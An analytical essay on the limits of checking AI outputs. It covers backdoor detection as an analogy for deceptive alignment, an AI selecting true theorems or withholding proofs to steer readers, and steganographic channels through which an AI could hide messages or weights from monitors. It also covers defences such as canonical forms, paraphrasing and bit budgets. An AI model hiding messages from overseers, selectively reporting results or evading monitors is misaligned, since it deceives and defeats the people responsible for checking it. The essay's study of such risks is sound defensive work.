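The defender wins by relearning the function. It labels a small random sample with the function it received, learns a new function from that sample, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) examples has at most about a 20 percent chance of including a corrupted one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the received function's label. If the class is efficiently learnable, the defence is efficient.

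Some classes, such as decision trees, allow faster defences. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions to route each input to a leaf, which holds the answer. If x* reached shallow leaves in both the honest and the backdoored tree, a large share of other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. If the backdoor is rare, x* must therefore reach a deep leaf in at least one tree. Uniformly random inputs rarely reach a deep leaf in the honest tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a billion reaches a leaf 40 questions deep. The defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs too many.

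If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than by guessing. Such circuits can represent any efficient program. In 2025 other researchers proved, also under cryptographic assumptions, that filtering a language model's harmful outputs is computationally intractable in some settings.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate during training and behave differently when it detects training is over. They acknowledge the analogy is imperfect because their game picks the trigger at random, while training might produce deception that appears only in particular circumstances. Relearning might also reproduce the deception, because a similar process created it. They have more hope for defences that examine how the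 model computes its answer, as the decision-tree method does. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers would also have the training data and the full record of training, which the defender in the game lacks and which might be enough to reveal the trigger.

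## True theorems chosen for a hidden purpose

If a sound proof checker has accepted a theorem's proof and the statement means what it appears to mean, the theorem is true. It can still cause harm through what people do after reading it, and whoever chooses which theorems they read has some control over what they do.

### An AI that only proves theorems

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky works towards this problem in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue on Arbital. Alice proposes ways to use a very powerful AI safely, and Bob looks for the flaw in each one.

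Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. When Bob objects, she seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link and surrounds it with layers of simulation. She also tells it nothing about humans, limits its answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive. She would then ask it which of two policies is better. Bob replies that she could not trust even that answer, because an AI with the wrong goals would pick whichever policy helped it.

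Alice's last design removes the need for trust. People write down theorems in advance in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms that can express almost all of mathematics. The AI sends a proof to a verifier, which outputs a 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. Nobody reads the proof, so its wording cannot carry a message. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. At MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, people spend most of their time thinking up theorems and rarely know for more than a few days which one they want proved. Bob estimates that Alice's box would put their field perhaps a week or a month ahead.

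So Alice proposes that the AI suggest the theorems. It might present the design of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors with the same goals as its own. Bob now expects the AI to hide a trap in the design. One known trap is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for $5 and promises $10^20 in return. An agent that thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true values the promise at $100 million and pays.

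The argument has four steps:

1. If people choose the statements and only a verified bit gets out, the AI has almost no influence.
2. For the problems that matter most, the hard part is knowing what to prove.
3. A useful AI therefore has to choose statements as well as prove them.
4. An AI that chooses statements can steer what its readers build, and a valid proof does not prevent this.

The dialogue asserts most of this without showing it. Bob concedes step 1 without proving it, and a fault in the verifier like the one found in Lean's kernel in July 2026 would invalidate it. One of the comments published with the dialogue points out that an AI can also cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. If people submit 20 theorems that the AI is able to prove, it can choose which ones to prove and so produce any of about a million patterns of success (1) and failure (0). They can trust every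 1, but a 0 may mean that the statement is false, that it is too hard, or that the AI chose not to prove it.

Step 2 relies on the experience of one small research group. Programmers often know exactly what they want proved, as with the round-trip theorem for lean-zip. Bob's standard is higher than usefulness. He asks whether the box would help save the world from other dangerous AIs, but he never considers whether a large supply of verified software might help do that.

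For step 4, Bob lists known traps and says he is very worried. He gives no example of a true theorem that leads a careful reader into one, and when he claims that the AI could coordinate with future AIs, he mentions a proof but doesn't present it. Better evidence comes from cryptography, economics and statistics, where correct results have already misled people or put them at risk. A result may be dangerous to know, describe a simplified world, or involve a constant with a secret weakness. Somebody may also have left out other true results because they were inconvenient.

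### Results that are dangerous to know

Suppose an AI proves that a certain method factors any n-digit number in about n³ steps. A common size of RSA key is 617 digits, so the method would take about 235 million steps, which an ordinary computer could do in less than a second. A reviewer would find no error in the proof, but anyone who read the theorem could decrypt messages protected by such keys.

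The harm such a theorem does depends on when it appears. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a fast factoring method for quantum computers. No machine could run it on a real key at the time, so cryptographers had time to design replacements for the encryption it could break. The US standards agency NIST published its first standards for these replacements in August 2024. A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would leave no time to prepare replacements.

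AI companies already search for results of this kind. Willison (2026), a programmer, noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 having Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography. Such searches help defenders if the people who rely on a broken cipher learn about it before attackers do.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers build on it, and faster algorithms may be possible in several fields if it is false. A disproof would not break any cipher by itself. The solving time could still grow faster than any fixed power of the number of unknowns, and RSA's security never depended on factoring taking exponential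 time, since the number field sieve is already faster than that.

A better proof checker can't help with dangerous results, because the danger depends on who learns them. Sometimes a producer can show that a method works without revealing it, as Eric Lu did at first with RSA-260. Somebody with a much faster factoring method could factor a few challenge numbers in public and give banks time to replace their keys. Rivals would still learn that a method exists and is worth looking for.

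### Theorems about a simplified world

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. He proved that bidders can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do. Suppose a licence is worth $100 to a company. If the best rival bid is $80, any bid above $80 wins the licence for $80, and a lower bid gives up a gain of $20. If the best rival bid is $120, the company can win only by paying $20 more than the licence is worth to it.

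New Zealand used second-price auctions in 1990 to sell rights to radio frequencies. The economist John McMillan later reported that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and that another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The government had set no minimum price. Vickrey's theorem is that bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, which doesn't guarantee the seller a good price when hardly anyone competes.

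Nothing suggests that anyone recommended the format in bad faith, but an adviser secretly working for one of the bidders could have recommended it with the same proof, and a proof checker would have accepted it. Bob fears something similar about tiling agents. An AI could prove, in a model without threats, that a design keeps its goals through any number of successors, yet the finished agent might give in to blackmail. The security proof for WPA2 left out key installation by accident, but an AI that wanted to mislead could search for a model with an omission that served its purpose.

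A minimum price would have fixed the New Zealand auction. In general, someone other than the producer can list how the real setting differs from the model, then ask for a theorem that covers the differences or try the design on a small scale. This works only for differences someone thinks of. People also tend to focus on the factors a theorem includes, so they may be less likely to think of the rest.

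### Constants with a secret trapdoor

Many cryptographic systems use fixed public numbers. A trapdoor is secret knowledge about such a number that lets whoever chose the number do something nobody else can feasibly do.

Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator that served as a precedent for backdoored models, has two such constants, P and Q. Both are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them, and sP means P added to itself s times. The generator keeps a secret number s. In each round it computes

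output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(sP)

where x(·) is the first coordinate of a point. Recovering s from sQ is infeasible. But suppose the person who chose the constants picked a number e first and then set P = eQ. That person can multiply the point behind an output by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number, which is enough to compute all later output. Trying every value of the missing 16 bits takes at most 65,536 attempts.

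Anyone can verify that P and Q lie on the curve and generate enough points, and those statements are true whether or not somebody knows e. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the constants for the standard that NIST published in 2006. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible trapdoor the next year. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that the NSA knows e. In 2012, an intruder replaced the Q in Juniper Networks' firewall software with an equally valid point, and the company didn't discover the change until 2015.

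In *A Kilobit Hidden SNFS Discrete Logarithm Computation* (2016), Joshua Fried and colleagues built a trapdoor into a prime number. Computers often agree on encryption keys by raising a public number g to a secret power a and publishing the remainder after division by a large prime p. An eavesdropper who can find a from that remainder can read the messages. The researchers' 1,024-bit prime looks random and meets the usual recommendations, but has a hidden algebraic form that allows a much faster attack. They used this attack to recover a secret power in a little over two months on a university computing cluster. Detecting the hidden form seems infeasible for anyone who doesn't know how the prime was built. The researchers also examined suspicious primes in real use and found no trapdoored prime in wide use.

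The usual remedy is to derive the constant by a public procedure, such as hashing the digits of π. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and whoever wrote the procedure cannot start from a secret and work backwards to the constant. This prevents both of the trapdoors described above, which depend on such a secret.

A published recipe gives less protection against a weakness that some constants have by chance. With 20 familiar numbers to start from, 10 hash functions, 10 ways to write the digits and 10 rules for trying candidates, there are 20,000 reasonable-looking recipes. If a weakness known only to the author affects one constant in 10,000, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one recipe produces it. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed this in 2014 by using an innocent-looking recipe to derive a curve whose constant contains "BADA55" in hexadecimal. A published recipe can also start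 from an unexplained number. NIST's curves come from hashed seeds that the NSA supplied, and the NSA has not published how it chose those seeds.

It is safer to fix the recipe for generating the constants first and then apply it to a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a later public lottery. The author then can't try 20,000 recipes and keep the best. An AI that suggests a cryptographic design and a proof of its security should therefore not also supply the constants.

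### Reporting only the favourable truths

A collection of results can also mislead a reader even when each result is harmless, relevant and true. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70 percent of the time, and a reporter who wants people to think it is biased tosses it ten times. If at least five tosses land heads, the reporter shows five of those heads and mentions nothing else.

A naive reader thinks the coin landed heads five times in five tosses. The biased coin does this with probability 0.7^5 and the fair one with probability 0.5^5, so the evidence favours bias by a factor of

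(0.7 / 0.5)^5 ≈ 5.4

A reader who knows the rule learns only that at least five of the ten tosses landed heads. That happens 95.3 percent of the time with the biased coin and 62.3 percent with the fair one, so the factor is 0.953 / 0.623, or about 1.5. If exactly five tosses landed heads, the full record favours the fair coin.

| What the reader takes the evidence to be | Factor in favour of bias | Chance of bias, starting from 50% |
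|---|---|---|
| Five tosses, all heads | 5.4 | 84% |
| Ten tosses, at least five heads | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten tosses, exactly five heads | 0.42 | 29% |

The reporter can weaken the evidence further by tossing more often. With 20 tosses, almost any coin gives at least five heads, so the factor for a reader who knows the rule drops to about 1.006, while the naive reader still updates by a factor of 5.4.

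A selection of true theorems can also mislead someone making a decision. Say a company asks an AI which of two storage systems is safer, and the AI can prove ten equally important comparisons, five in favour of each. It reports only the five that favour the first system, with machine-checked proofs. A second proof checker would confirm all five, but the company would still wrongly believe that the comparisons favour the first system overall.

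Failed attempts matter for the same reason. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of results on long-standing problems. Willison wrote that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but had not disclosed how many others it had spent that much on without solving them. Solving ten of 12 problems would be a very different achievement from solving ten of 1,000, even though the ten proofs would be equally valid.

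### When readers can force full disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that readers can sometimes defeat selective reporting. They assumed that the reporter cannot lie, and that readers know both how much evidence exists and which conclusion the reporter favours.

In the coin example, readers can treat every toss they don't see as tails. A reporter who got seven heads then gets a factor of 0.42 by showing five and 2.3 by showing all seven, so the reporter shows all seven. Readers are right to assume the hidden tosses are tails. If they instead assumed that five visible heads meant about six in total, anyone with seven or more would do better to show them all. Only reporters with five or six heads would then show five, and those with six would soon want to show their sixth as well. That would leave only reporters with exactly five heads showing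 five.

Proof checkers help to satisfy the condition that the reporter cannot lie. The other assumptions are harder to meet.

Readers may not know how much evidence the reporter has, a problem the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have no evidence about it. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller lacks evidence or is withholding it, so they treat every silent seller's product as having a quality of about 41. Sellers who know that their product is worse than that stay silent. The problem is worse with theorems, because there are infinitely many true ones and nobody can treat every missing theorem as evidence against an AI.

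A hidden purpose removes another assumption, that readers know what the reporter wants them to believe. Readers know which way to be suspicious only if they know that the reporter wants them to think the coin is biased. If they don't know which storage system the AI prefers, or why, they can't tell which missing comparisons to worry about.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), participants who received no report did not lower their estimates enough, and those with bad news took advantage of this by staying silent.

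It helps to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. The storage company could write its own list of ten comparisons and require an answer on each, counting "no proof found" as an answer. It could also use a second AI to argue for the other system, although that protects the company only if the two AIs don't share a goal. Bob's objection applies again to the list, because someone at the company has to know what to ask.

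### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing effort equal to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

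Experts cannot check manuscripts at that speed. Many run to more than 100 pages (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. About 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

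Because no one can read everything, it matters more which problems and results are chosen. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, citing the New York Times, reports that a team at OpenAI compiled sets of unsolved research problems after its models had mastered olympiad questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company published the results it judged significant enough.

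The model may have chosen some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, part of the release came from the arrangement that worried Bob, in which the AI both proposes and proves the theorems.

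Nobody has shown that a hidden purpose guided any of these choices by the company or the model. The motives on record are ordinary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

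The choice of theorems can also be steered without anyone planning it. The Leiden Declaration, which 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warns that questions suited to AI may get priority over others as technology companies become more involved in mathematics. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* lists this among the declaration's main concerns. AI systems also influence which results people regard as important. Leech and colleagues note that the release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems, a list that reflects AI judgments of importance.

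Anyone who read only the manuscripts would see only successes. The 372 families are about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems, while an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 percent. The true rate could be above 9 percent if the company held back correct but minor results, or below it if only full solutions count, since OpenAI says only 63 percent of the 372 problems are completely solved.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is a group of nine unpaid mathematicians that formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. A week before the release, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked companies that publish many results at once to explain how they chose the problems, say how many of comparable difficulty their models had failed to solve, and publish the prompts behind every result. OpenAI disclosed how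 many problems it had attempted but not which ones had failed, and it published prompts for only ten results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has called on the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Depositing a list of the problems before the evaluation would be better still, because outsiders could then notice if the missing results all favored the same conclusion.

A few weeks later OpenAI announced further results and tried other ways of releasing them. Engadget reports that OpenAI published the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and asked a group of experts, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain it. OpenAI left the release of a set of physics results to another group, which had published nothing by then. Expert groups can find errors and missing assumptions that a proof checker would miss. But AGMAI had also asked companies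 not to direct how people come to understand their results, and OpenAI chose who would first explain these results.

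## Hidden messages in valid outputs

Even if people choose every question, an AI can often choose among many correct answers, and its choice can carry a message to anyone who knows how to read it. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. A checker that accepts every correct answer will also accept the one that carries the message.

### How much a free choice can carry

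Suppose the accepted set for a task has M members. The producer and a receiver can agree in advance on a meaning for each member, so a single output can convey any one of M messages. That amounts to

log2 M bits

No agreement can get more out of one output, because the receiver can only ever see M different things.

If 20 employees of the payroll company earn the same salary, the sorted list can put them in any of 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The specification allows every one of these orders, so the choice of order can carry log2(20!), or about 61 bits. With one payroll a month, a single list could hide a card number, but an AI model is far too large to send this way.

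| Secret | Size in bits | Monthly payrolls needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-digit bank card number | 53 | 1 |
| An encryption key | 256 | 5 |
| The weights of a one-terabyte AI model | 8 × 10^12 | About 130 billion |

The company can close this channel by specifying that employees with equal salaries keep their order from the input file. Only one list is then correct, so the choice of list can carry log2 1 = 0 bits. Enforcing the rule takes little computation if the program returns each record's original position, since the positions must rise within each group of equal salaries. The rule doesn't help if the producer also prepared the input file, because the message could already be in that file's order.

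The formula counts only the choice of output. A program can hide more bits if it can also vary its running time or refuse some files.

### Prisoners and treaty monitors

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who plan an escape while a warden reads all their messages. The warden will put them in solitary confinement if he detects a code. Ordinary encryption would give them away, so they have to hide that they are exchanging secrets.

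Simmons (1985) explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the idea came from work on monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments in one country would send encrypted readings to another. To be sure that the transmissions contained nothing else, the host country would get the means to decrypt them and compare each reading with what it expected. Simmons pointed out that this check fails if two different encrypted versions decrypt to the same reading. The host finds the expected reading either way, but a receiver who can tell the versions apart learns one bit from which of them arrived. He called this a subliminal channel.

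Digital signatures can hide much more. In one scheme that Simmons examined, an n-bit message has about 2^n valid signatures, so the choice of signature can carry n hidden bits. The signature on a 1,024-bit message can therefore hide 128 characters of text. Anyone can still verify the signature as usual, but to read the hidden text, the receiver needs the sender's secret signing key and could also use it to forge signatures. J. M. Pollard broke this signature scheme within a week of Simmons's talk, but Simmons had found a channel of the same size in a second scheme.

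### How a checker could notice

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's problem as a statistical test. Let P(y) be the probability that an ordinary producer delivers output y, and Q(y) the probability that a producer hiding messages does. Cachin measured the difference between them by the relative entropy

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log2(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and then the warden can do no better than guess.

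Take two employees on the same salary, and suppose ordinary sorting programs leave them in file order 90 percent of the time. A producer that uses their order to send an encrypted message leaves them in file order only half the time, because encrypted bits look like coin tosses. The relative entropy is

0.9 · log2(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log2(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A checker that flags a program whenever the pair is reversed detects the hidden message half the time and wrongly flags an ordinary program 10 percent of the time. If it instead checks 20 independent pairs and flags a program when five or more are reversed, it misses a hidden message only 0.6 percent of the time and wrongly flags an ordinary program about 4 percent of the time. But if ordinary programs put ties in random order, the relative entropy is zero and no number of pairs will help.

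Cachin warned that such results depend on an accurate description of ordinary outputs. Random bits can hide a message perfectly if people normally send random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send them. Nobody has such a description for the reasoning that language models write out. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting examples of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which examples are innocent. They reproduce a strangely worded passage by OpenAI's model o3 and write that it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt to encode something.

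### Messages that no efficient test can notice

A sender can rarely match the distribution of ordinary outputs exactly. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) sets a weaker requirement, that no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage in telling message-carrying outputs from ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues later used the same kind of requirement for backdoors in trained models.

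They proved that a sender and receiver who share a secret key can meet this requirement if one-way functions exist. The sender uses only outputs that the ordinary source could have produced, and a function that depends on the key guides the choice among them. The proof has three steps:

1. If true randomness guided the choice, the outputs would follow the ordinary distribution exactly, and no test could notice anything.
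2. Without the key, no efficient test can tell the function's results from true randomness.
3. A test that noticed the hidden messages could be used to tell them apart, which contradicts step 2.

Hopper and colleagues showed that secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. A test that could expose every steganographic system would therefore break most of modern cryptography, which relies on these functions.

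The proof assumes that the source is unpredictable enough that no next piece of output has a probability of one half or more. It also assumes that the sender can draw many independent samples of what the source might produce next. Hopper and colleagues call the second assumption the weakest point of their constructions, because a person cannot keep writing the same letter as if for the first time. Software that runs a language model can come much closer to meeting it, since it can restart the model from the same point as often as needed.

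### Who would read the message

A hidden message does harm only if somebody or something acts on it. One possible receiver is an outside accomplice who arranged a key in advance. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a model and hides the model's weights in ordinary answers to customers. At the traffic they assume, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a day. The attacker's software hides the message, possibly without any misbehavior by the model.

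Another copy of the same model could also be the receiver, if several copies work on a project and read one another's code. All copies have the same weights, so they could share a secret that training left there without ever sending it. A later model could receive messages if developers train it on text that an earlier model wrote, though it would have to learn how to read them. (Such text can also pass on traits without containing any message.)

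Some people doubt that hidden messages can get past a careful checker, because the checker could do whatever the receiver does to find and read them. They are right if the checker has everything the receiver has. For example, if the company checking the outputs also owns the program that receives them, it can run that program on each output first and see how it reacts.

The argument fails if the receiver has a secret key. The proof by Hopper and colleagues holds even if the checker knows everything about the method except the key. The sender and receiver do not need to share a secret beforehand, because a variant of the system works with public-key encryption, in which the sender uses a key that the receiver has published.

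Two copies of one model are a harder case. The developer also has the weights, including any secret they contain, but may not know how to find it among billions of numbers. It could ask another copy to translate a suspicious text. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that a model might occasionally put its hidden reasoning into plain language, but with many false reports of wrongdoing. The agenda lists how to filter those out as an open question.

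Anwar and colleagues propose testing the readers instead of the text. The tester gives a text to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the key, and measures how much the text helps each with some task. Suppose the text raises the receiver's score from 50 to 80 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60. The difference between the two gains is 20 points, so two-thirds of the receiver's 30-point gain is unavailable to the sentinel.

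This comparison can reveal a message that no test of the text alone could detect. But the tester needs access to the receiver, or to something that can read the message equally well, and must choose a task for which the message is useful. This may be possible when the sender and receiver are copies of the same model, but an outside accomplice is unlikely to take part.

### What language models can do

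Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models working without tools fall well short of the ideal sender in these proofs. According to the survey by Anwar and colleagues, models can hide simple messages when researchers instruct or train them to, and can reason in simple codes, but do worse with more complex content. In one experiment, the behaviour emerged from training against an overseer. AISI cites two 2025 experiments as evidence that models can develop ciphers spontaneously.

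Steganographic methods with cryptographic guarantees usually need longer chains of calculation than a language model performs internally. AISI therefore considers it unclear whether a model could learn them, or whether training would encourage it to. A model that can write and run programs doesn't have this limitation. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites recent work in which AI agents with tools built sophisticated steganographic systems.

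Models also vary greatly in their ability to recover hidden messages. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three of the smaller current models an ordinary question, a secret message and a rule for hiding it, and collected 7,200 answers. In one test, all three models tried to read the messages hidden in the same 158 texts. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

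Researchers usually count an attempt as successful if the reader returns the original message, but Tailor and colleagues found that this can undercount or overcount successes. In 168 answers, the message was there but the reader missed it. In another test, they changed one character of the hidden message in each of 58 texts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message for 44 of them, possibly because it guessed a likely word instead of reading every letter.

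The researchers reconstructed the message in 706 answers from patterns that the instructions had not specified. A checker that looked only for the expected pattern would have missed these messages. The researchers found some of the patterns by studying the answers, so they treat this result as exploratory, but the same procedures produced no matches in 1,500 comparisons with unrelated messages. The models were told to hide a message, so the study measures what they can do, not whether they would do it unasked.

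### Leaving only one valid answer

The rule about tied salaries is an example of a canonical form, which leaves exactly one acceptable way to write each answer. If a program factors a number into two primes, requiring the smaller prime first removes the one bit that their order could carry. Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature per message, which closes Simmons's channel. A simple reference program could similarly define the one acceptable compressed file for each input to lean-zip.

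*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for everything that AI agents send out. An agent that sends N different images can hide up to log2(N!) bits in their order, so the filter sorts them by a hash of their contents. Sorting would scramble the charts in a report, where order matters, so the filter keeps the order of any sequence that a trusted program has signed. The filter's operator then has to rely on that program not to hide anything.

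A canonical form works when the accepted answers are different ways of writing the same thing. Two website designs differ in substance, so no sorting rule can turn one into the other. The company can sometimes keep the answer hidden and allow only questions that have the same reply for every valid answer. "What is the tenth-highest salary?" is safe, but "Who is tenth on the list?" may not be.

Even text from a language model can have a nearly canonical form. A model normally chooses each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, question and seed should therefore give the same text. Rinberg and colleagues use a separate trusted server to check each word against what the seed should have produced. Small calculation differences between machines still leave an attacker some freedom. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they estimate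 that this leaves less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity for hidden messages, so the one-day theft would take more than 200 days.

The check confirms that the text is the model's genuine output. Rinberg and colleagues note that it gives no protection if leaking is part of the model's intended behaviour, because the leaked message would then exactly match the text the trusted server expects.

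### Why the shortest proof is not a practical standard

Proofs can vary a great deal, since their steps can come in different orders and use different intermediate results. Claude's proof about lean-zip has 32,000 lines. If each line allowed just one choice between two options, the proof could carry a hidden message of 4,000 characters.

Accepting only the shortest proof of each theorem, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short, would in principle remove this freedom. Anyone can show that a proof isn't the shortest by presenting a shorter one, but confirming that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter text. For a proof of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, there are about 2^7992 of these, and nobody knows a general method that avoids an enormous search. The shortest proof could also change whenever somebody added a useful theorem to the library it relies on.

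The corresponding standard for ordinary text would be the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute for every text. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, proposes estimating this complexity to detect hidden messages, and claims to prove that hiding a message always increases it if the text keeps its meaning. The payroll seems to be a counterexample. If an honest program shuffles tied employees at random, an order that carries an encrypted message takes about as many bits to describe as the random order it replaces.

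A fixed limit on a proof's length is easier to enforce. It leaves some room for a hidden message, but a proof of at most 8,000 bits cannot carry much more than 8,000 hidden bits.

### Discarding the proof after checking it

If people only need to know that a theorem is true, they can destroy the proof unread once a program has checked it, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue. But mathematicians often want a proof for its ideas, which may matter more to them than the theorem. A destroyed proof also can't be checked again. After the error in Lean's kernel was discovered in July 2026, people who had kept their proofs could run them through the corrected version, but anyone who had kept only the results would have needed new proofs. A company could instead store the proofs where only checking programs can read them, but it would then have to trust the storage.

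Nobody can discard a program in the same way, because people need to run it.

### Rewriting the output

Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden can destroy any hidden message by replacing every message with a fresh one from the ordinary source. They also proved that hidden messages can survive if the warden may make only limited changes. In practice, rewriting has to preserve the meaning, which leaves room for some hidden messages. One twentieth-century censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

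The rewriting software should be independent of the producer, because another copy of the same model might recognise the message and keep it. Rewriting a program can also introduce mistakes, so the company has to repeat its tests and proofs on the new version.

Dimgba and Williams tested whether rewriting texts could remove messages hidden in their word choice, using 104 hidden messages. When they rewrote every text, the receiver fully recovered only one message. When they rewrote only the texts flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms, the receiver fully recovered 103. A more sensitive setting gave better protection, but it also led to changes in 35 of 104 innocent texts. Even when the receiver couldn't recover a complete message, part of it may have survived.

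Shportko measured how much hidden information 300 texts could carry before and after a language model paraphrased them. Paraphrasing reduced the capacity from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14. At the lower rate, a five-kilobyte report could still carry about 70 bits, more than the order of the 20 tied employees could. The estimate comes from one hiding method and one family of models, which wrote, read and paraphrased all the texts.

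Metere obtained better results with more drastic changes. He measured how much a receiver could still learn about each hidden bit. The full filter reduced this to zero for every text channel he tested. The default setting, which makes only changes that readers would not notice and blocks obvious passwords, reduced it by an average of 60.2 percent. He wrote the hiding methods himself, so the filter might not stop methods he didn't think of.

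Some properties can't be made uniform without ruining the output. If every image had the same average brightness, many would be useless, so Metere's filter rounds the brightness to one of eight levels. Average brightness can then carry at most log2 8 = 3 hidden bits per image.

### Limiting the number of bits

A company can also limit how much the producer may output. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, however capable the producer is, but few useful programs or designs fit into a handful of bits. The limit also has to cover repeated use, since 256 yes-or-no answers could carry an encryption key. Metere's filter therefore keeps an allowance for each destination, subtracts the estimated hidden capacity of messages sent there, and refills the allowance over time. When the allowance runs out, the filter delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

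This protects large secrets better than small ones. At two bits a day, a 256-bit key would take 128 days to leak, and the company could have replaced it by then. But a signal telling an accomplice to go ahead with a plan needs only one bit, and Metere acknowledges that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

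## Training data that passes its filters and still changes the model trained on it

AI outputs can change a model that trains on them even when they contain no hidden message. Suppose the payroll company has a language model write out thousands of pay calculations, keeps the ones with the right totals, and trains a second copy of the model on them. The filter checks only the totals, and the second copy may learn other things from the calculations besides arithmetic.

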